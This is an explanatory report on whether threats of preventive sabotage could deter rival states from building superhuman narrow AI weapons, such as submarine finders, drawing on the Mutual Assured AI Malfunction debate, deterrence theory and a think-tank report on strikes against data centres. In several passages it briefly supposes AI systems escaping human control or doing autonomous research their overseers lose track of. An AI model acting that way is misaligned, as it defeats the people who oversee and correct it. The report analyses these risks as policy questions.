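# Preventive sabotage and deterrence against rivals' superhuman narrow AI projects

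## What narrow AI projects are and how sabotage is meant to deter

Suppose that a state keeps part of its nuclear arsenal on submarines, and its intelligence service learns that a rival is training an AI system to find them. The system's only job is to estimate where the submarines are from sonar recordings, satellite images and other traces they leave. It does not work well yet, but if it ever does, the rival could hope to sink the submarines at the start of a war, before they fire their missiles. The state's leaders can ignore the project or spend money on quieter submarines. They can also warn the rival to stop and threaten to sabotage the project if it continues, or sabotage it at once without warning.

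The case is hypothetical, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, among the breakthroughs that AI could bring and that might erode nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, are better known for proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer a state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They chiefly had in mind bids for superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI project aimed only at finding submarines is much smaller, and perhaps easier to hide. Few authors have asked directly whether threatening sabotage would work against such projects, so much of the answer has to be inferred from the debate on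 general AI.

### Narrow, general and superhuman AI

The best-known way of sorting AI systems by breadth and performance comes from a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates the two separately. A system is narrow if it performs a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general if it performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The performance scale runs from no AI to superhuman, meaning better than every human. Most of the levels in between are defined by comparison with skilled adults. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile and an exceptional one the 99th. Only a system that is both general and superhuman counts as superintelligence.

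Superhuman narrow systems have existed for years. Morris and colleagues' examples are AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and the game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. They put Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, one level below superhuman. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, also treats AlphaFold as superhuman because its predictions are more accurate than those of the most capable scientists. The same paper points out that computers have long beaten people at arithmetic. Whether superhuman performance in one domain is cause for alarm therefore depends on the domain.

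A narrow AI project is a program to build AI for one domain, such as submarine detection or network intrusion. Superhuman narrow AI far exceeds the best human experts in one domain without matching them across most others. A domain can be fairly wide. Chess is a single task, while breaking into a computer network takes several, from finding software flaws to deciding what to do once inside. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the split between narrow and general AI too binary, partly for this reason. They propose five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. An AI hacker would rank above a chess program on such a scale, and probably above a submarine detector too.

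The choice of comparison group also matters. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and propose to score AI systems on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits a general system, whose strengths tend to be uneven. A navy would learn very little from it about a sonar system, because most adults cannot read a sonar trace. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, which is more useful here. Even so, a system might outperform every sonar analyst and still lose track of submarines too often to be useful in a war. A state deciding whether to interfere therefore needs to judge the system by how well it tracks submarines.

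### Two ways to build a narrow tool

IBM's engineers built Deep Blue from the start to play only chess. Such specialization made early progress manageable, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, but the field has since moved toward general models that developers can then adapt. They can train a model further on data from one domain, or leave it unchanged and give it better instructions and tools.

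A weapons program could build a narrow AI from scratch or adapt a general model. A system for finding submarines would probably need a good deal of purpose-built work, because sonar recordings of foreign submarines are scarce, secret and unlike most of the text and pictures from which general models learn. A network intrusion tool could start from a general model, since these already read and write code. These examples are inferences from how the systems work, not descriptions of actual programs. The difference matters to a saboteur because a project built from scratch has its own team, data and perhaps computers, whereas an adapted one shares most of its foundations with a commercial product.

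Morris and colleagues note that a general system may perform better on some narrow tasks than it does overall. A dangerous skill could therefore appear in a general model even if no one set up a narrow project to produce it.

### How a threat deters

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by attaching a penalty to it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, divides deterrence into parts. It draws on earlier work by Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organization RAND. The deterring state sets a red line, the act that it says will bring a response, and makes a threat, a commitment to impose a penalty if the other side crosses that line. MIRI gives the example of Taiwan, which the United States wants to dissuade China from invading. The implicit red line is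 the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat is possible American military intervention and severe economic harm.

Deterrence works only if several conditions hold. The other side must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to explain where the line is and see when the other side crosses it. The threat must be credible, which in MIRI's usage requires both capability, the technical means to carry it out, and will, the resolve to do so even though the response will also harm the deterring state. The threatened loss must outweigh what the other side expects to gain, a property MIRI calls potency. And the other side's leaders must weigh what they could lose against what they could gain, though they need not be perfectly rational.

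It is hard to choose a red line for the submarine finder. If the state draws the line at fielding the system, its submarines may already be exposed by the time the line is crossed. It could draw the line at training instead, but a violation could be hard to detect because training happens indoors, on computers that may look like any others.

Threats deter by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail; MIRI's example is arming an ally so that it can better resist an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions can. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the submarine finder would be worth 100 to the rival if it worked, costs 20 to build and has a 60 percent chance of success. The expected gain of 60 exceeds the cost, so the rival goes ahead. Under denial, the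 prospect of sabotage might cut the chance of success to 15 percent. The expected gain would then be 15, and the project would no longer be worth starting. Punishment leaves the chance of success at 60 percent but adds a penalty. If the rival sees an even chance that the deterring state will carry out its threat, the penalty must exceed 80 to outweigh the project's expected net gain of 40.

Threats to sabotage AI projects are mostly threats of denial, since they aim to convince the rival that its effort will fail. Denial is harder to distinguish from punishment toward the top of the escalation ladder, which ranks hostile acts from mild and covert to severe and open. MIRI notes that a state has crossed from denial into punishment once it threatens things outside the rival's AI program. A state can also practice denial without attacking anything, for example by making its submarines quieter,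 which lowers the chance that a rival's project to detect them will succeed.

A deterrent threat works only if the rival knows about it in advance and believes that the attack will not come if it holds back. A state that only wants to wreck a rival's project needs no red line and does best to keep quiet beforehand. If a deterrent threat has to be carried out, it has failed, although the attack may make the next threat more believable. Secret sabotage is poorly suited to deterrence because the rival may not recognize it as an attack. A training run that fails for reasons nobody can identify may set the rival back, but if the rival blames bad luck, it will not learn to fear sabotage. In the submarine case, the rival has already begun, so the threat has to make it stop. Strategists call this compellence and generally consider it harder than deterrence.

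### Preventive and preemptive attack

"Preemptive" and "preventive" are near synonyms in everyday speech, but RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes them. A state launches a preemptive attack when it expects an imminent enemy attack and would rather strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In a preventive attack, the threat is further off, but the attacker would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it, for instance when the enemy may acquire a powerful new weapon. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were preventive attacks. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually does not accept preventive ones. RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum, with no sharp boundary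 between them.

Sabotage of an AI project that is still in training falls near the preventive end, because the danger is that the rival could use the submarine finder in some later war. It would be closer to preemption if the system were working and the rival seemed ready to use it. Writers do not always keep the two terms distinct. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, and Hendrycks and colleagues write of both "preventive sabotage" and "preemptive attacks".

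### Second-strike capability and mutual assured destruction

Missile submarines matter because they are hard to find, which helps a state keep its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. If two states both have it, neither can gain by striking first, because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction (MAD). It requires that each side's weapons survive and that each side's cities stay exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union protected that exposure with a 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses that might have let one of them strike and then block the retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,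 stresses that the nuclear peace came from secure retaliation, because neither side could disarm the other. A system that finds submarines would weaken that security. It is a tool for counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities, and a state facing it could no longer be sure that enough of its arsenal would survive.

### The question and three positions

Writers concerned with general AI or superintelligence have put forward all the main positions on whether the threat of sabotage would keep a state from building superhuman narrow AI for purposes like this. Hendrycks and colleagues' paper presents even the transparent ocean as a possible result of advanced AI, not as a separate project that a state pursues.

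Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter one another from destabilizing AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects. MIRI argues that the threat they describe is unlikely to deter effectively or keep relations between the powers stable. Two separate proposals put resilience first. Mazarr would combine it with mutual promises not to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would combine it with ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

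## The case for threatening sabotage against narrow weapons programs

The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from what a government would fear if a rival came close to building superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and become too powerful for any other state to resist. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both outcomes threaten a state's survival, so its leaders would rather disable the project than wait to see which one occurs. If the rival's leaders foresee this, they have less reason to begin the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, because they regard a large AI project as fairly easy to sabotage.

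### The ladder and its safeguards

The escalation ladder proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues starts with espionage, which does no damage but lets a state learn what its rival is building. The second rung is covert sabotage, which leaves the rival with a disappointing system and no obvious sign of interference. The third is overt cyberattacks, which do visible harm, so the rival knows it was attacked. The fourth is physical strikes on data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues think states probably will not need. On the top rung, a state threatens things unrelated to AI or moves on to wider hostilities.

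A state could try to protect its project by building underground, since nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. It would also raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for the AI chips the project needs. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the smaller underground facilities that already exist. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the finished site, and rivals would have years to interfere before it opened.

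In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They say a developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on research. Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded and directs.

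Easy sabotage also makes the standoff unstable, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to stabilize it. Rivals should explain the escalation ladder to one another, as nuclear powers once mapped the steps toward a launch, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should keep AI chips away from rogue states and extremists, since the threat of sabotage deters only leaders who weigh consequences. Better cyberattacks would reduce rivals' need for missiles, and placing data centers in remote areas would keep cities out of the line of fire if missiles were used anyway.

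The remaining measure is to tell destabilizing projects apart from acceptable uses of AI, so that a state does not sabotage every data center it can reach. The threat of sabotage is supposed to help with this, because a government that wants its rivals to leave its data centers alone has a reason to let them check what happens inside. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding military preparations.

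Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with the plan to spell out the escalation ladder, since a rival that mistakes an attack for bad luck gets no warning from it. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this worry by pointing out that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible. That holds only if the state knows that someone attacked its project.

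### Why generality might not matter

The best evidence for extending the threat to narrow projects is the list of "superweapons" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, which they sort into two tiers. Weapons in the lower tier, such as next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that could cripple a country's infrastructure all at once, would bring "subnuclear dominance". Their owner could expect to win a conventional war, but its enemies would keep a working nuclear deterrent. Weapons in the upper tier would bring "strategic monopoly" by removing that deterrent too. Technology that made the ocean transparent would expose the enemies' submarines, and a system that tracked mobile launchers would expose their mobile land-based missiles. A good enough missile defense could then stop whatever survived a first strike.

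Each of these weapons does one job. A missile defense has to intercept missiles, and it works no better if its software can also draft contracts. This suggests an argument for treating narrow projects in the same way as general ones:

1. States have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens their survival.
2. A weapon that took away a state's ability to retaliate would threaten its survival.
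3. A narrow project could produce such a weapon without producing superintelligence.
4. States therefore have reason to sabotage that narrow project too.

Hendrycks and colleagues supply the first two steps. The third is an inference from their list and the most open to doubt, since a transparent ocean may prove impossible to build, or only a superintelligence may be able to build one. If the third step holds, though, it is hard to see why the AI's breadth should matter to the state whose submarines are exposed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines superintelligence, for this debate, as a system that exceeds human capabilities across all strategically important domains. But a state whose survival depends on one of those domains has reason to fear a system that excels only in that one.

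How much cause a state has to threaten sabotage depends on its nuclear forces. Britain relies on submarines alone to deliver its nuclear weapons, so a rival that could track submarines throughout the ocean could disarm it. Russia also has mobile launchers and missiles in silos, and a rival would have to neutralize all of them. For most nuclear powers, then, one narrow project would bring a rival closer to a strategic monopoly but would not be enough to achieve it.

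The case for threatening sabotage is weaker for the lower tier. A state that fears a crippling cyberweapon may prefer that the weapon never exist, but it can still deter the weapon's use by threatening nuclear retaliation, without attacking the project building it.

A narrow project may also be easier to deter than a bid for superintelligence. A project is worth starting if its chance of success (p) times its value to the state pursuing it (V) exceeds its cost (C), so the threat of sabotage deters by denial once it pushes p below C/V. The hypothetical submarine finder in the previous section was worth 100 and cost 20, so its threshold is 20 percent. Suppose a bid for superintelligence costs 1,000 but is worth 50,000 to its backers, because they expect it to bring them every other weapon as well. They would go ahead with any chance of success above 2 percent, so the threat of sabotage would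 have to push their chance below that to deter them. But this comparison depends on narrow projects costing a lot relative to their value. If the submarine finder cost only 2, its threshold would also be 2 percent.

The threat would also be easier to state. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie sabotage to concrete national security interests, and they concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would do little to shape a rival's expectations. A warning not to build a system that tracks missile submarines is far more specific. The rival's leaders would know what it prohibited, even if inspectors later had trouble telling whether they had complied.

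### Signs that MAIM's authors meant something larger

Hendrycks and colleagues give intelligence recursion as their example of a red line. They define it as fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, and distinguish it from research in which people use AI as an aid. They imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed, then setting them all to work on better AI. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of research would fit into a year. A state's small lead might grow until nobody could close it, and its own scientists might lose track of what the systems were doing.

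A submarine finder would never cross this line, however well it worked, because it does no AI research. It would also be unlikely to escape human control as superintelligence might, at least if it only estimates positions from sensor data. This mostly removes one of the two dangers that motivate MAIM, so the case for sabotage has to rest entirely on what the rival might do with the weapon.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with far superior AI could keep developing and fielding new superweapons faster than anyone else, and that this matters more than any particular superweapon. Many traditional military imbalances are "costly but bearable" by comparison. A state that falls behind in one technology usually has time to respond, for instance with quieter submarines. If its rival had superintelligence, each response might be out of date before it was ready. By this reasoning, most narrow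 weapons would be bearable. A transparent ocean might not be, particularly for Britain, but that would be because of what that weapon does, and the reason would not apply to other narrow projects.

The advice on military competition also suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider every AI weapons program a fair target. Alongside deterrence, they want states to compete, including by adopting AI-enabled weapons such as drones and carefully bringing AI into military command and control. If every AI weapons program were a fair target, a government that followed this advice would be inviting sabotage. Their wish to spare acceptable uses is less informative, because their example is a data center that merely runs AI services for consumers, which leaves open how they would classify a secret naval laboratory.

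Another difficulty is that a narrow project may be small enough to shield. The argument that states cannot shield their projects applies to the world's largest supercomputers, which would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars to protect. A narrow system trained on far fewer chips might fit into a modest building or an existing bunker, avoiding that delay and expense. If the military had instead adapted a commercial model, rivals could still attack the large data center, but the same center might be running the consumer services that Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect.

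Threatening narrow projects could also undermine MAIM's purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will push their rivals toward safer methods by tying sabotage to especially risky kinds of development, such as recursion. A rival that gave up recursion and spent the money on specialized military systems would be responding roughly as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. If those systems drew the same threat, the rival would have gained little by changing course.

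The paper therefore supports at most a limited extension of MAIM to narrow weapons programs. A project that could by itself remove a state's ability to retaliate fits the reasoning behind MAIM, although it falls outside the example red line. Most AI weapons that armed forces now want, such as targeting systems for artillery, do not fit that reasoning. An intrusion tool may fit, depending on whether it could reach the systems that control nuclear weapons.

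### Self-defense and ambiguous red lines

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues have called the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that threatens its project is trying to preserve some balance of power. They call the threat proportionate when the other side seeks complete power, because such power could let it escape nuclear deterrence. They accept that few people now see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

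The reply is weaker when the rival seeks a smaller advantage. The superpowers' navies hunted each other's missile submarines throughout the Cold War, and neither country treated this as grounds for attacking the other's laboratories. A state that wanted to call sabotage of a submarine-finding system self-defense would have to show, before it worked, that the system differed from decades of sonar improvements. The law on preventive attacks would be little help either. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument can still cover a narrow project that would end a state's ability to retaliate, but it is much harder to sustain for one that would only make the state's submarines somewhat easier to find.

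Critics have also objected that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line. David Abecassis, one of the critics, argues that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Outsiders don't know exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Some laws similarly require people to act reasonably without defining the word.

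The power grid example fits narrow projects badly. The generals' threat concerns an attack on the United States, and a rival can stay well clear of that by not attacking. The threat does not forbid developing cyberweapons, which states do develop. A threat against a narrow project has to stop the development itself, and a rival may be unable to stay well clear of the forbidden work. For example, the same research on underwater sound can help a navy find foreign submarines and hide its own. A vague warning might stop nothing, because the navy sees its work as ordinary, or it might seem to forbid work that no navy would give up. It is also hard to know how much the ambiguous threat has protected the American grid, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

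Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguity need not last. Governments can clarify their intentions in continuing talks, and if talks fail, they can use an early, mild act of sabotage to signal that the rival has crossed a line. This is a plausible way to send the message to a narrow project, but if the intelligence is wrong, the state will have attacked a harmless laboratory.

They also argue that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that is determined to continue, because the rival must spend resources on protection. They add that if it hardens its project and refuses all demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Both benefits are smaller for a narrow military program. A small project costs less to protect, and armed forces routinely keep their submarine research secret, so secrecy is weak evidence of their intentions. Many critics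 doubt that states would believe the threat.

### Planning to intervene against a Chinese AGI project

In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought the question of sabotage to a wider public. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and now helps run the Indo-Pacific work of CNAS, a Washington think tank. He assumes, without forecasting a date, that AGI is imminent or already exists. He considers what the United States and China might do in four phases: while both pursue it, when one is about to achieve it, when only one has it and when both do. He warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot observe it.

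One of his nine recommendations is that American policymakers hold an exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants Washington to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, and to find technically sophisticated ways of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

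The report discusses force more openly than this list suggests. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage saying that a "laggard state" whose rival already has AGI could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also quotes his remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also considers preventive strikes before China has AGI. But he describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez. At an online event after the report came out, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense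 and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

Stokes therefore wants the government to plan for attacks, including air strikes, but does not recommend carrying them out. Some headlines omitted this distinction. Collins (2026), in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed the instruction in the title to Stokes. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, said that the report suggested strikes and that many people had criticized the idea as reckless. CNAS (2026) had introduced the report in its newsletter as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

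Critics objected to the proposal itself as well as to headlines about it. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, ran a headline calling the proposal reckless in the extreme. It objected that the report turns a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and so pushes technological competition toward open war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, similarly warned that striking data centers because of how China might someday use them could start a war between two nuclear powers. These objections apply even if preventive strikes are only an option for planners. They would apply at least as strongly to strikes on a narrow project in a shared data center, where the attacker would risk the same war to stop a single weapon.

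Stokes writes about AGI, but part of his analysis is relevant to narrower programs. He argues that AGI would not produce geopolitical power by itself, because a state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives, and this might sometimes be unworkable. He thinks AGI could shift the balance of power in five ways, one of which is through new military capabilities. If he is right, much of the military danger lies in particular applications, and a project to find submarines starts with a particular application. An American planner could conclude that such a project deserves attention sooner than a general model does. The planner could also decide to wait, because the application may fail without sabotage.

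None of the nine recommendations is for Washington to announce a red line. Stokes wants the United States to know when it might intervene, but MAIM requires the rival to know too. American officials could use the diplomatic channels he proposes to tell Beijing, but they would first have to agree on what to say.

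## The case that the threat would not deter

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, which MIRI published as his own view rather than the institute's, argues that MAIM fails several of the seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, which the deterring state must be able to monitor and explain. The rival must also believe that the deterring state is both able and willing to carry out its threat. Finally, the threatened loss must outweigh the rival's net gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to potential losses and gains.

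Abecassis writes about superintelligence, so applying the conditions to a narrow project requires inference. For a narrow project, the threat is easier to explain and may not need to be as large, but the deterring state will find it harder to detect violations and to do lasting damage.

### Red lines for a narrow project

Abecassis considers the lack of clear red lines that states can monitor the main problem with MAIM. He objects that a red line at intelligence recursion comes very late. By then the rival has systems that could go from ordinary programming to, for example, building a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, and other states have little time to react. A submarine finder built from scratch would give more warning. The rival's navy would have to collect recordings, train the system, test it at sea and connect it to the navy's sensors, so a deterring state could draw its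 red line several steps before the system became dangerous. The rival could still cross that line gradually by "salami slicing", making advances so small that none of them seems to justify an attack, and much of the progress in sonar has probably come in such small steps.

An intrusion tool adapted from a general model would give less warning. General models improve at many things at once, and Abecassis notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Developers can make a finished model considerably more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. A company could therefore cross a red line on hacking without meaning to, and its government might find out only afterward.

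*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even progress toward superintelligence is difficult to observe. Almost any narrow project would be harder to monitor, because a small laboratory offers less to see. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat depends on detecting violations, and detecting them depends on the inspections. A state would first have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. He thinks this would be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. A navy would have another reason to resist, because inspectors checking whether it could find their country's submarines might also learn how it hides its own.

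A state can say plainly that it will not tolerate a system for tracking its missile submarines, but the warning would reveal that the state thinks such a system could work. A rival that had considered the idea hopeless might then pursue it.

### When sabotage only delays

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a large AI project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version. The computers may be of different types and belong to different organizations, which would make it hard for one attack to reach them all. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles.

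A small project has fewer sites to attack. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, but this objection hardly applies to a single naval laboratory. He also warns that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to block the attack. A system for finding submarines could not do that. But a small project also has less to replace after an attack. If its staff are unharmed and its data and software are backed up elsewhere, the rival may soon be able to resume work on other computers.

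Abecassis bases some of his doubts on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both slowed down but kept going. He has yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, as he acknowledges. More fundamentally, the rules and the organizers' judgment largely determine how much damage an attack does. The exercises are better evidence of what people choose to do, and these players chose to carry on under sabotage. But they were racing for advanced AI, and a navy with one detection project might give up sooner.

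Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar result using game theory. He first models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. When they play once, both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Sabotage in this model is an action both sides take, not a threat that keeps them from racing. Competition gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes more plausible when he adds shared dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI. A submarine finder poses few dangers to its owner, so it gives the two sides less reason to cooperate.

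Abecassis argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to grow into punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, but denial may not deter unless it makes failure almost certain. A state that expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance is unlikely to abandon its project over a possible delay. To deter it, a rival would probably have to threaten to attack targets outside the AI program or even to start general hostilities, with a much higher risk that the conflict gets out of control.

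How far this applies to a narrow project depends on the cost of restarting it. The hypothetical submarine finder was worth 100 to the rival and had a 60 percent chance of success. If sabotage wrecked it and rebuilding cost 5 and restored the same chance, the rival would rebuild, because it would be paying 5 for an expected gain of 60. Delay would stop it from rebuilding only if the system lost most of its value in the meantime, for instance because the other navy had made its submarines quieter. The value would have to fall below about 8, or below about 33 if restarting cost 20. The rival might also give up if it expected saboteurs to ruin every new attempt, but they would have to find and reach the project each time.

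A milder punishment could deter a narrow project. With an even chance of punishment, a penalty above 80 was enough to deter the submarine finder. With the same chances of success and punishment, the penalty would have to exceed 58,000 to deter the bid for superintelligence that was worth 50,000 and cost 1,000. Sanctions might impose a penalty of 80, but a penalty of 58,000 might take a war. However, a state that can stop a project with sanctions does not need to threaten sabotage. Rivals also have the least reason to attack projects with small prizes. A system that could disarm Britain would be worth so much to an enemy that the threatened penalty would again have to be very large.

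Leaders may also respond to costs more predictably when the stakes are lower. Abecassis thinks risk aversion could help MAIM, because a government may avoid a huge investment that sabotage would probably ruin, even if the expected gain is positive. But he worries that fear, ambition or domestic pressure could lead a government to gamble on superintelligence anyway, and that it may be reluctant to restrain the private companies involved. Most submarine detection projects would be ordinary weapons programs, which governments cancel fairly often.

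### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A rival could reasonably doubt a threat to sabotage every dangerous narrow project, since even Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, does not expect states to attack them all. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the national security site Lawfare, the host suggested that a system superintelligent only at cyberattacks or at creating biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks replied, "It would depend." He thought biological capabilities would worry superpowers mainly because rogue actors might get them, which gives the superpowers a reason to cooperate. He said some cyber capabilities might prompt sabotage, and that AI that could locate nuclear submarines or mobile launchers could be more destabilizing.

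Exercises about general AI also suggest that resolve depends on the stakes. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, in which participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". A narrow AI that improves sonar is less likely to provoke that reaction.

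The target state may also be able to deter the sabotage, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by launching one against an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American threats as evidence that deterrence works without precise red lines. If they are right, the same threats should make China hesitate to sabotage American data centers. An attack that damaged only a small laboratory would be much less likely to bring nuclear retaliation, so this objection is weaker for a narrow project, unless the project shares its computers with banks and hospitals.

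### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear retaliation very likely and a first strike therefore unattractive. They think MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. The last column of the table extends their comparison to narrow projects.

| Nuclear deterrence | Superintelligence, according to Wildeford and Delaney | A narrow project (inference) |
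|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | Missing, because progress is gradual | Easier to define, but progress is still gradual |
| States see the missiles coming | Missing, because states could hide projects or misjudge them | Harder, because the project is smaller |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another state's methods | Little different |
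| The victim can still retaliate | Uncertain, because AI might break its defenses | Likely, unless the tool threatens nuclear forces |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain, because developers could rebuild or move | Less likely, because rebuilding is cheaper |
| The weapons stay under control | Uncertain, because AI might escape control | Likely for a submarine finder, less so for an autonomous hacker |
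| Both sides understand all this | Missing, because MAIM is not yet widely known | Missing, because states regard military research as normal |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such comparisons judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Their reply holds for narrow projects too, because disrupting a laboratory of any size does not require forces that can survive a first strike.

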